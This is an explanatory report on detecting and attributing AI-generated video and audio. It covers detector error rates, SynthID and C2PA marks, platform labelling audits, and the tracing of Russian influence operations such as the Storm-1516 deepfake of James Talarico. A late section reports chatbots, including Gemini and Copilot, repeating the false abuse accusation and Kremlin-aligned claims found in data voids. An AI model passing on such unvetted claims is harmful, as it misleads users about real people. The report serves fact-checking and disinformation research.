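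The wording of the question also affected the results. A small version of Qwen3.5 labeled 20% of the fakes as fake when asked for a simple verdict, and 98% when asked to assess several aspects of the clip. GPT-5.5 was more consistent. Its verdict was almost always "real", but its numerical ratings were more informative, with an AUC of 0.62 (0.5 is chance).

Chatbots did better in Lin and colleagues' test of political videos, where GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.85, higher than any specialised detector in the study. But those videos had already circulated, and fact-checkers or journalists had verified them. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid chatbots benefit from retrieving information online. If so, GPT-5 may have drawn on what others had written about a clip, either online or in its training data, instead of detecting signs of fakery in the video. That is a legitimate way to check an old clip,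 but it can't help in the first hours after a new one appears, and in Grok's case the supposed news reports supported the wrong answer.

Neither test covers the newest chatbots, which may do better. Some services can separately check for a watermark, but this works only if the generator added one.

### Why most flagged clips can be real

The probability that a flagged clip is fake depends both on the detector's error rates and on how common fakes are among the clips it checks.

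Suppose a platform checks 10,000 clips, of which 1% are fake, with a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips. The detector flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real clips. It classifies 95% of all clips correctly, but only about 16% of the 590 clips it flags are fake.

Dolhansky and colleagues made this argument in 2020 and thought that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake. At one in a million, the same detector would flag more than 50,000 real clips for every fake it caught. Synthetic video is far more common now, but false positives remain a problem wherever fakes are a small minority. They inflated the Canadian election study's count of AI images on Bluesky, for example.

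A fact-checker usually starts with a clip that is already suspect, perhaps because a new account posted it and nobody else filmed the event. If 5,000 of 10,000 such clips are fake, and the detector flags 4,750 of the fakes and 250 of the real clips, then 95% of the flagged clips are fake.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 19, which is the 95% detection rate divided by the 5% false-positive rate. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, a probability of 16%, and even odds become 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.

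The best existing detector on CivicBench caught 39% of fakes at a 5% false positive rate, so a positive result multiplies the odds that an item is fake by only about 8. The table compares the two.

| Share of fakes before the check | Chance of a fake if the 95% detector flags the clip | Chance of a fake if the 39% detector flags the clip | Chance of a fake if the 39% detector doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
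| 1% | 16% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 83% | 66% | 14% |
| 50% | 95% | 89% | 39% |

In the last column, a clip that had an even chance of being fake still has a 39% chance after the weaker detector has passed it, so a negative result gives a journalist no reason to publish. The calculation assumes that detectors make errors as often on suspicious clips as on others. They may make more, since clips that puzzle people can also be hard for software.

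### What a score of 99% means

Many detectors report a score as a percentage. A score of 99% means a 99% probability that the clip is fake only if the detector's scores are well calibrated and fakes are as common among the clips being checked as they were in the data used to set the scores.

If a detector is perfectly calibrated on a collection that is half fake, 99 of every 100 clips it scores at 99% are fake. A score of 99% therefore multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 99. On a platform where 1% of clips are fake, a detector working as designed would raise those odds only from 1:99 to 1:1, so a clip scoring 99% has a 50% chance of being fake.

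Real detectors are rarely that well calibrated, because new generators and new kinds of footage shift the scores. In Lin and colleagues' test, Hive Moderation had the highest AUC of the commercial video tools, 0.78, but labelled only 44.5% of the videos correctly at the standard threshold. It ranked fakes above real clips fairly well, but the threshold was wrong for this material. A different threshold could have fixed many of the errors, but users can't choose one without a set of similar clips whose origin they already know. Lin and colleagues point out that people who need a detector usually don't have such a set.

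### Altered parts, languages, skin tone and recording quality

Partly altered clips are hard to detect because most of their content is genuine. Many video detectors score a sample of frames and average the results. If someone inserts five false seconds into a one-minute interview, eleven twelfths of the frames are real and lower the average. The same happens within a frame if only one of several faces is fake. In Chandra and colleagues' collection, detectors were 31% less accurate on videos that mixed real and altered faces than on other videos. They were also 17% less accurate when something other than a face was altered, such as an object or the location, a gap that widened to 35% after retraining.

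Some influence operations combine real and synthetic material, which can make their fakes harder to detect. In Matryoshka's celebrity videos, usually only the voice is synthetic, so a detector that analyses only the picture may find nothing wrong. Starting from a real photograph can also help a fake evade detection. Liang and colleagues tested detectors based on language models on clips made by the video generator Wan 2.2. The detectors caught 70.5% of clips generated from text alone, 42.7% of those generated from a real first frame, and 28.3% when the generator also received the real last frame.

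A detector works best on material like its training data, so its accuracy can depend on language. Even after retraining, the voice detectors in Chandra and colleagues' study were about 7% less accurate on other languages than on English. Nearly four fifths of the study's collection was in English, and Müller and Choong's listening game used only English. Detectors may therefore be less accurate on deepfakes in Armenian or Hungarian than these results suggest.

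The same reasoning applies to skin tone. If a training set contains few dark-skinned faces, the network has fewer examples to learn how real skin looks under different lighting, and may make more errors on those faces. The evidence in these tests is thin, however. Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference by skin colour for images, but thought the detectors might have done too badly overall for a difference to show. Developers have designed some detectors to reduce differences in error between demographic groups. One of these had the highest AUC of the academic video detectors in Lin and colleagues' test, so reducing such differences need not make a detector worse overall.

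Noise and compression can hide the traces a detector relies on. In Chandra and colleagues' study, background music lowered the accuracy of voice detectors by about 18% and made them miss many more fakes. Deepfakes often have added music, so an operator can weaken a detector without trying to. Video loses fine detail each time a platform compresses it. When Liang and colleagues simulated the effects of sharing clips on social media, their language-model detectors went from catching 46% of fakes to catching 1.4%.

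Lin and colleagues found, by contrast, that extra blurring and compression made little difference to most detectors. Their clips came from social media and had already lost much of their detail, and many of the detectors performed too poorly to get much worse. A fact-checker should look for the earliest and sharpest copy of a clip before running a detector, since a copy that has passed through several accounts may no longer contain the evidence a detector needs.

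## Watermarks, signed metadata and tracing a clip to a tool

Detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident. Many AI companies also mark their output deliberately, with a watermark hidden in the picture or sound, signed metadata attached to the file, or both. A mark that survives is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, and it can point to the company whose tool made the clip. Without a mark, an investigator can still try to match the accidental traces to a known generator.

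### Watermarks in the picture or sound

Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID, had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Google. The company that runs the generator adds the mark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains that after the generator finishes an image, a separate neural network called an encoder makes small changes to it that people can't see. A matching decoder later looks for those changes without needing the original image or the user's prompt. The mark can also carry a payload, a short string of bits that could, for example, identify the model. In audio, the mark sits in the sound's frequencies.

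Outsiders had limited ways to read SynthID until 6 October 2026, when Google opened its checking website to the public. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google says Apple will follow soon. For video and audio, the site shows which segments carry the mark. Google's Gemini app also scans the picture and the sound separately. That could help with clips like Matryoshka's, in which a cloned voice follows genuine footage, if the voice came from a tool that adds the mark.

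A detected mark means that a tool using SynthID probably generated or edited the file, but it doesn't show how much of the content is false. In March 2026 the Tehran Times, an Iranian state-affiliated newspaper, published a satellite image that supposedly showed damage to an American radar site in Qatar. Çıtak reports that the SynthID check exposed it as a real picture of a naval base in Bahrain, altered with a Google AI product. The watermark could reveal the use of the Google product, but somebody must have recognised the base by other means. A genuine clip might also carry the mark if a witness had brightened it with the same product.

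A clip may still be synthetic if the check finds nothing. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, cites the site's guidance that the tool that made it may not use SynthID, or that heavy editing and compression may have weakened the signal. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* adds that very simple pictures and very small edits may not hold a detectable watermark.

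In Google's own tests on images, a version of SynthID for partner companies detected 99.72% of watermarked images under the harshest changes the team tried, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best system detected 83.37%. Suppose a newsroom got the same results on 10,000 suspicious clips, half of them fake, and 40% of the fakes came from tools that add the mark. The check would flag about 2,000 clips, of which only about five would be genuine, but about 3,000 of the 8,000 clips it didn't flag would be fake.

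Watermarks are harder to preserve in video than in still images because nearly every platform compresses video. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) describes video compression as probably the most common damage to circulating content, and as the hardest kind to reproduce when training a watermark. Few studies of image watermarks test for it.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested openly available video watermarks on six clips after ordinary compression. At their default strength, PixelSeal and Video Seal each failed the benchmark's accuracy requirement on one clip, with 94.9% and 92.2% of the hidden bits read correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Doubling the strength solved the problem but reduced picture quality to some extent. Raising it much further made Video Seal less robust, partly because compression also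 damaged the stronger pattern.

The watermark in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) survived moderate compression, halved resolution and a changed frame rate on all three test clips. Heavier compression made it unreadable in two, and it did not survive cropping. A variant that survived cropping failed when the frame rate changed. Both tests used very few clips, so they are better evidence of design trade-offs than of how often a watermark survives on a real platform. Google's documentation for its public checker gives no accuracy rates.

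People can also remove watermarks on purpose. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. They also consider forgery, which means adding a watermark to content that never had one. A politician who wanted to dismiss real footage as a deepfake could point to a forged watermark on it.

Visible marks, such as a logo in the corner, are becoming less useful to viewers. *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, August 2026) reported that the invisible SynthID mark would stay. Viewers of a clip without the logo have to check for the invisible mark themselves or rely on the platform to do it.

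### Content Credentials attached to the file

Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. When a camera, editing program or AI generator saves a file, it can attach a record of where the content came from, what edits it made and whether it used AI. The record includes a hash, a code computed from the content that will no longer match if anyone alters any part of the content. The device or program then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.

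To check a file, software recomputes its hash and compares it with the recorded one. It uses a public key to verify the signature, then looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. If all three checks pass, the user knows who signed the record and that neither the record nor the content has changed since.

A valid credential doesn't make the content true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the file truthfully represents events. If Storm-1516 used a camera that supports the standard to film an actor posing as a whistle-blower, the video would have a valid credential. The core standard also doesn't record who made the content, although extensions can add this.

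A missing credential proves little because adding one is optional and ordinary handling can remove it. Many genuine clips come from cameras and apps that never added one. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes and screenshots among the things that can break the metadata. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials.

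One remedy is to combine watermarks with signed metadata. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with Australian, British and Canadian partners, describes "durable" credentials. If a file loses its metadata, software can use a watermark, or a fingerprint computed from the content, to find a stored copy of the credentials. OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks alongside credentials on images in May 2026 and extended the watermarks to audio in July. Its checking service, described in *Content provenance*, accepts images and audio but not video.

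Video tools differ in whether and how they label clips in metadata. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) examined clips made with seven tools. Those from CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe and OpenAI carried C2PA metadata. Kling's clip had a different AI label, and Luma's had no AI label in its metadata. The researchers used the Gemini app to check for SynthID watermarks and found one only in Gemini's clip. According to Simons, the app reads only Google's marks, so this check could not have found another company's watermark.

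### What platforms do with the marks

Most viewers will never inspect a file, so watermarks and signed metadata help them only if platforms read these signals and display a label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms that say they use such signals, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. X, where Storm-1516 and Matryoshka do much of their posting, was not among them.

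In late 2025, Washington Post reporters made a clip with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see this. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms tested, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

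A larger test the same month also found that labels were unreliable. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only content from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often missed content from theirs.

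Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that results had improved somewhat by a second audit in the first half of 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. The generators were partly at fault, since Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to output from its own meta.ai service. The device used to upload a file also affected whether it was labelled.

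These figures probably overstate how often platforms would label a covert operation's clips, because the auditors used tools from well-known companies and an operator can choose a tool that adds no marks. Neither audit covered X.

Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read its metadata for internal purposes without showing it to users. An investigator who downloads a public copy of a clip may therefore find no credentials even though the platform received them. The platform may not have kept the original file, or may not be willing to share it.

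Platforms can also label genuine footage as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal against a mistaken label on human-made work.

### Matching an unmarked clip to a generator

The statistical traces that detectors look for differ between generators. To use these differences to identify which tool made a clip, researchers train a classifier on clips labelled by generator, not just as real or fake.

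*SAGA* (Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) identifies which of 19 video generators made a clip. An existing image model turned each frame into numbers, and a second network analysed patterns within frames and how they changed over time. This network was first trained to separate real from synthetic video, then to identify the generator using only 0.5% of the labelled examples. In the second stage, the team focused training on clips from different generators that were hardest to tell apart, which raised overall accuracy from 55% to 95%.

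Accuracy was 99% for MoonValley, 73% for Sora and 57% for DynamiCrafter. All the Sora scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the test had only about 15 Sora clips, so the 73% figure is very rough. Most of the generators date from 2023 and early 2024, so the high overall score may not hold for current ones.

The main limit is that a clip may come from a generator missing from the training data. Kundu and colleagues' system could recognise video from unfamiliar generators as synthetic with over 99% accuracy, although the detectors in more recent tests did much worse on new tools. Naming the generator is harder, because an ordinary classifier can only choose from the names it has learned. A classifier trained on 19 tools will attribute a clip from a twentieth to one of those 19, unless it has some way to reject the clip. *Face-trace* (2026) warns that this makes such classifiers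 unreliable on output from unseen models.

Researchers have tested rejection, where a classifier declines to name a generator, mainly on still images. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) trained a classifier on 17 generators and then added images from ten others. The classifier named the right generator for 95.8% of images from the 17 it knew. When it also had to reject images it was unsure about, its combined score for naming and rejecting was 0.875 out of 1. It did worst on modified versions of known generators, which it confidently mistook for a related model. This weakness matters for influence operations because anyone can modify an openly released model.

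*Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which doesn't require training a new classifier. It extracts a fingerprint from a clip and searches a collection for the most similar ones. In principle, investigators could cover a new generator by adding examples of its output to the collection. The abstract reports "a Rank-1 accuracy of 20.5%", but it is unclear whether this is the full score or the lead over rival methods. If it is the full score, the closest match came from the right generator only about one time in five.

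Investigators who can't name the tool behind a fake may still be able to link it to other fakes from the same tool. The *Face-trace* system takes face images it can't match to a known generator and sorts them into groups that may each come from one unknown generator. Applied to video, the same method might show that clips from apparently unrelated accounts came from one unusual tool. If the tool is popular, the match is very weak evidence that the same people made the clips.

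### What the name of a tool can yield

If a commercial service made the clip, the company may hold the customer's name, payment details, login addresses and prompts. After Graphika recognised Synthesia's avatars in the Wolf News videos, Synthesia found and banned the customers.

The company first has to connect the clip to an account, which it can do if it has kept a copy of the clip or a log of what it generated, or if the watermark's payload identifies the customer. Even then, the customer may have used a false name or bought access from a reseller. Outside investigators also need the company to be willing to share its records, or a court that can order it to. An AI company in China, for example, has little reason to answer a request from a European fact-checker.

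Anyone can run an openly released model on their own computer without an account, which leaves no such records. The developer may have built in a watermark, but cannot make users keep it. Gowal and colleagues list better security for open models among the problems still to solve. Even if a classifier correctly identifies a clip as the output of Alibaba's Wan 2.2, for example, anyone who had downloaded the model could have made the clip. Some websites run open models for paying customers and do have records, but the name of the model doesn't show which website to ask.

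Clips made with open models may be easier to detect, as the *DF26* tests suggested, but an investigator can ask a commercial service for the operator's records.

### Labelling rules and what they do to covert operators

Governments have begun to require marks that companies previously added voluntarily. Their rules place duties on the company that makes the tool, the person who publishes the clip, the platform, or some combination.

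| Rule | Main requirement | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Generators mark output in machine-readable form; people who use AI professionally disclose deepfakes | Start date of 2 August 2026 in the Act as adopted |
| China's labelling measures | Services add visible labels and metadata; platforms check for them and label AI content | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large AI companies mark output and offer a free checking tool; large platforms display provenance data | 2 August 2026 for AI companies; 1 January 2027 for platforms |
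| US state election laws | Usually a disclaimer on political deepfakes near an election; some states prohibit certain deepfakes | More than 20 states have passed laws; courts have blocked some |
| X's rule on war footage | Paid creators disclose AI-generated video of armed conflict | Announced on 3 March 2026 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add marks, so an investigator can't determine from the August date alone which tools had to comply by then. In October 2026 OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU, citing the Act. A related code of practice could help investigators trace a clip to a tool because, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), it encourages metadata that identifies the AI system, its provider and the time of generation. The paper also describes EU recommendations that the largest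 platforms label deceptive synthetic media and keep the label when users share it.

China's rules make platforms more responsible. A platform that detects signs of AI in a file without metadata must label the content as suspected AI. A service may supply content without a visible label if the customer asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must then keep records of the customer for at least six months. Those records could help the Chinese authorities trace a clip, but they are less likely to help foreign investigators of a pro-Chinese operation.

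American election laws are older and vary by state. Texas passed one of the first in 2019, making it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws, one restricting deceptive election deepfakes and the other requiring platforms to remove or label them. The judge found that the restriction violated free speech and that the platform law conflicted with federal protection for websites that host users' posts.

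There is very little evidence that any of these rules deter covert operators, who are unlikely to add a disclaimer and are often beyond the reach of a state's prosecutors. Requirements on toolmakers don't depend on the operator's honesty, but they may push operators towards unmarked tools. The Tehran Times image shows that state-linked publishers don't always avoid marked tools, although the newspaper published it under its own name.

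The best evidence on how a rule works in practice concerns X. Under its March 2026 policy, creators who post undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and repeat offenders lose it permanently. X said it would find violations through Community Notes and metadata from AI tools. *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026), an AFP report carried by Arab News in mid-March, quoted Joe Bodnar of ISD as saying the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI content about the war. One paid-for account ignored a request from X's head of product, Nikita Bier, to label an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire. The clip stayed online and drew more than two million views.

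Bodnar's observation is not a count, and X did not tell AFP how many accounts it had penalised. Some creators may have stopped posting such videos without anyone noticing. The penalty may discourage people who post for advertising revenue, but it matters little to an operator on a government salary and does not affect fake accounts outside the revenue programme.

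## Tracing a clip to the people behind it

Investigators rarely see an AI company's customer records, so they work mostly from the traces an operation leaves elsewhere. They can often tell from these traces that two clips came from the same people long before they can identify those people.

### What investigators compare

Investigators usually start with the accounts that posted the clip. Creation dates, sign-up countries and posting times are sometimes public. A single month-old account proves little, since people join X every day, but if hundreds of accounts were opened on the same morning and post on a shared schedule, they almost certainly have one operator. Matryoshka posts only from Monday to Friday, which suggests that it has paid staff but doesn't show who pays them.

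Websites leave firmer traces because somebody has to register a domain name and rent a server, and operators who build many sites tend to do this in batches. Two sites on one server may still be unrelated, because hosting companies put many customers on the same machine. Investigators therefore look for overlaps that unrelated customers would rarely have, such as using the same private server to redirect visitors.

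Scripts and templates can also connect clips. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University discovered Storm-1516 this way in late 2023, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026). New YouTube channels were posting videos in which supposed whistle-blowers talked about corruption in Ukraine. The videos had a similar look and script, and a similar set of accounts promoted each one. The overlap in accounts made the match much more convincing, because anyone can copy a script, but an imitator would also have to get those accounts to post the copy.

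Investigators usually need leaked documents, payment records or secret intelligence to link a network to a named person or funder. In the New Hampshire robocall case, a $150 payment connected the magician who cloned Biden's voice to the consultant who ordered it. Intelligence agencies may have informants inside an operation or messages they intercepted from it. This can be the best evidence, but agencies rarely publish it because that could expose the source.

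### Tracing Doppelgänger through its websites

Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) is a good example of attribution from infrastructure. Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, was tracking Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for copying the websites of real newspapers. The paper describes an October 2026 campaign that used written posts and AI-generated images, but investigators could trace a deepfake from the same accounts the same way.

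More than 50 X accounts, all opened on 6 or 7 September, posed as worried Israelis and French voters. Each posted once, in synchronised bursts between 7 and 9 October. More than 1,000 other accounts then spread these posts with a technique that Alethea calls "Invisible Ink", in which an account replies to popular posts, such as celebrity news, by quoting the original post without adding any words. Monitoring tools that search for keywords often miss these replies. Alethea estimates that the accounts posted at least 150,000 of them, of which about 38,000 were still visible on 10 October.

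Every amplifying account that Alethea sampled was created within the same eight and a half hours on 5 October. Nearly all had blank profiles and names made up of a common first name, an American surname and four random characters.

The links in the posts are better evidence. A reader who clicked one went to a throwaway domain, then to a cloaking page, which can show moderators something harmless, then to a redirect server, and then to a forged article on a copy of Le Parisien, Le Point or the Israeli site Walla. All 16 throwaway domains led through one cloaking page and one redirect server. Whoever controlled that server decided where every reader ended up, so the links almost certainly had a single operator.

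Registration records support this. The copies of Le Parisien and Le Point were registered seven seconds apart on 12 May 2025, and the copy of Walla 90 minutes later. If two unrelated people had each registered a site at a random moment that day, the chance of a gap of seven seconds or less would be about one in 6,000. The chance of a gap of 90 minutes or less would be about one in eight, so the third registration is weak evidence by itself. A firm that registers domains for several clients could also produce a very short gap.

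Alethea has "high confidence" in the match with Doppelgänger, based on resemblance to earlier operations. None of the preceding evidence shows that Doppelgänger was the operator. Alethea had seen Doppelgänger use Invisible Ink in 2024, earlier reports had described the same kind of redirect chain, and Doppelgänger had copied all three outlets before, under web addresses that differed mainly in their endings. The resemblance is close, but public reports had already described these habits, so an imitator could have learned them.

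Other investigators connected Doppelgänger to the Russian state. The US Justice Department attributed it to two companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, acting at the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency analysed leaked documents from the Social Design Agency and found that France and Israel were among the company's standing targets. These findings are about Doppelgänger in general, so they apply to the October posts only if Alethea is right that Doppelgänger made them.

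### What "high confidence" and "linked to" mean

Private investigators borrow much of their vocabulary from intelligence agencies, which use "confidence" to describe the quality of the evidence and words such as "likely" to describe the probability of the conclusion. The US intelligence agencies' writing standard defines "very likely" as a probability of 80% to 95%. Companies don't have to follow that scale, and few readers would know whether they do.

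Graphika assessed with high confidence that Storm-1516 had made two videos attacking James Talarico, a Texas Senate candidate, and called them "very likely" deepfakes, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). The second judgment leaves some room for the possibility that the operators filmed an actor.

| Wording | What it claims | Example |
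|---|---|---|
| "High confidence" | The analysts consider their evidence strong, though they could still be wrong | Alethea on Doppelgänger |
| "Very likely" | The conclusion is probable, whatever the quality of the evidence | Graphika on whether the Talarico videos were deepfakes |
| "Most consistent with" | One explanation fits better than the others the analysts considered | Citizen Lab on Israeli involvement in the prison video |
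| "Linked to" | There is some connection, which could be anything from a payment to a shared website | News reports that call an operation "Russia-linked" |
| "Aligned with" or "pro-" | The content serves a state's interests | Graphika on the Wolf News videos |

"Linked to" is the least informative of these phrases, and it is very common in headlines. Readers can't judge how much a link matters until they know what it is.

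The name of a network can also mislead. Storm-1516 is researchers' label for a group of similar clips, accounts and websites, and nobody has shown that it corresponds to one office or company. DFRLab calls such a group an "information manipulation set". When analysts attribute a new clip to Storm-1516, they mean that it belongs with the earlier ones. If they add a clip by mistake, it becomes part of the pattern they use to judge later clips and can lead to more mistakes.

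Microsoft's naming system separates the network from the state more clearly. The company calls an emerging group "Storm" followed by a number. YAC News reports that Microsoft renamed Storm-1516 "Neva Flood" after judging that a Russian state actor was responsible. Most researchers and journalists still use the old name.

### The accusation against James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account in the name of Zyon Lewis posted two videos. In them, a man alleged that Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate, had sexually assaulted him at a San Antonio middle school in 2012. The race was one of several that could decide control of the Senate.

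The accusation was false, but the operators had combined it with real details. Talarico taught at that school from 2011 to 2013, and a real Zyon Lewis was one of his pupils. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports a telephone interview with Lewis the day after the videos appeared. He said "it's not me", called the video "very bad AI", and said Talarico had been a great teacher who never abused him. He thought someone had taken pictures and posts from his Facebook page. The X account's name closely resembled that page's address, which supports his guess.

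Lewis's denial settled the main question. The only evidence in the videos was a former pupil's apparent account of what had happened to him, and Lewis, the pupil, said that he had not made them and that nothing had happened. People who have suffered abuse sometimes deny it, but in this case that would mean Lewis had published an accusation and then disowned it a day later. His denial was also stronger evidence than the statement from Talarico's campaign, which blamed "AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories", because a candidate would have reason to say that about a genuine accusation too.

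Lead Stories also ran both videos through Hive Moderation's detector, which scored them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. The fact-checkers noticed lips that didn't match the sound, an unusually still body and a monotonous voice. Hive labelled fewer than half of the clips correctly in Lin and colleagues' test of political videos. Very few of those clips were genuine, so most of the errors must have been missed fakes. A high score from Hive therefore deserves more trust than a low one.

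Even a perfect detector could have shown only that software had made the picture and the voice, not whether the story was true. A real victim might use a generated face to stay anonymous, and a hired actor could tell the same lie with a real face. Hive would not have helped expose the actor's lie, but Lewis's denial would have been just as useful.

Investigators learned less from the X account. NewsGuard found that someone had created it in September and signed up from Romania, according to a PolitiFact fact-check reprinted in *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake* (Ravitch, 2026). The date suggests that the operators prepared the account about a month in advance, or bought it from someone who had. The country is very weak evidence of who was behind the account. Alethea found that most of Doppelgänger's amplifying accounts had labels pointing to Turkey, but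 saw no sign of Turkish involvement, and warned that users can mask their location.

### Why researchers blamed Storm-1516

Graphika, Linvill at Clemson, and ISD all attributed the Talarico videos to Storm-1516. The videos most closely matched an October 2024 smear against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Like Talarico, Walz had been a schoolteacher, and a man posing as one of his former students accused him of sexual abuse. One video promoting that story had millions of views. "The story is recycled," Linvill said of the Talarico videos, as quoted in *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026).

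Linvill told PolitiFact that the operators had used a paid actor from West Africa against Walz, whereas the Talarico videos imitated a real man who had an account on another platform. The operation therefore reused a script it already had, with AI replacing the actor. Imitating a real person had an advantage over using an unknown actor, because anyone who looked up the accuser would find a real former pupil. But they could also contact him to check the accusation.

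A shared script alone would be weak evidence, because anybody could have read about the Walz smear. But the videos also spread in what Sellers describes as the operation's familiar sequence. Linvill found that about 15 marketing bots reposted them first, before larger political accounts took them up, including one with more than 185,000 followers. Several research groups agreed, which makes a careless mistake less likely, but they compared the same posts with the same history, so they could all have made the same wrong inference.

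*AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day. YAC News traces the figure to Alethea, which gave it to The New York Times as views of both videos, so the number of people was probably lower. Sellers cites a Straight Arrow News count of more than 500,000 views by Wednesday 21 October. The two counts may cover different posts or hours, and neither shows how many of the viewers were bots or Texan voters.

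By 22 October X had suspended the account, but other accounts had already shared the accusation. Before election day the operation attacked two more Democratic Senate candidates, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine. YAC News reports that these clips were genuine local news broadcasts with new words dubbed over them in synthetic voices. As with Lewis, those impersonated were able to expose the fakes, with both television stations saying the claims were false.

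US intelligence agencies did not publicly confirm who made the Talarico videos, although some coverage implied that they had. On 21 October Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, described a classified briefing on Russian efforts against their party. Landay (2026) reports in *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* that Warner cited news stories when he mentioned Talarico. Sellers treats Warner's remark as support for the researchers' conclusion, but Warner may only have been repeating what those researchers had told reporters.

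The briefing is better evidence of a general campaign. Matishak (2026) adds in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* that the assessment also covered China, Iran and North Korea, and found no country trying to tamper with votes. The public has only the two lawmakers' account of the assessment, and both belong to the party they say Russia is targeting.

### Chatbots that repeated the accusation

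AI assistants also spread the false story. The morning after the videos appeared, NewsGuard asked several of them whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim. So did Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, which cited pages that did not mention the matter. "Yes" was narrowly accurate because an X account had accused him, but anyone reading that answer would assume the accuser was a real former pupil.

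In her article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, attributes these answers to a "data void". When a claim is new, reliable outlets may not have covered it yet, so a chatbot that searches the web mostly finds material from the people spreading it. Brandt thinks the operators may have benefited without trying to influence the chatbots. She also argues that such a story can reach a much broader audience through chatbots than through a social media post. That is possible, but the article gives no figure for how many people asked about Talarico in those hours.

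GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested the problem more systematically, with questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. Each model gave 128 answers. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its answers, and Mistral did so in 71%. The researchers chose those topics because they lacked reliable coverage, so the rates would probably be much lower for ordinary political questions.

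### From Storm-1516 to Russian military intelligence

Researchers can attribute a clip to Storm-1516 by studying public posts. They need evidence about money and orders to connect Storm-1516 to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and most of that evidence is secret.

Early evidence suggested that Storm-1516 was run from St Petersburg by former colleagues from the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" that Yevgeny Prigozhin ran there until his death in 2023. Microsoft calls the operation a likely offshoot of the agency. According to YAC News, NBC News reported that the video team probably works from an office in the city, and Linvill's team found that the operation had repeatedly hired West African migrants living there as actors. This is good evidence that the operation is Russian, but it doesn't show that the state runs it, because private propagandists could have hired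 the same people.

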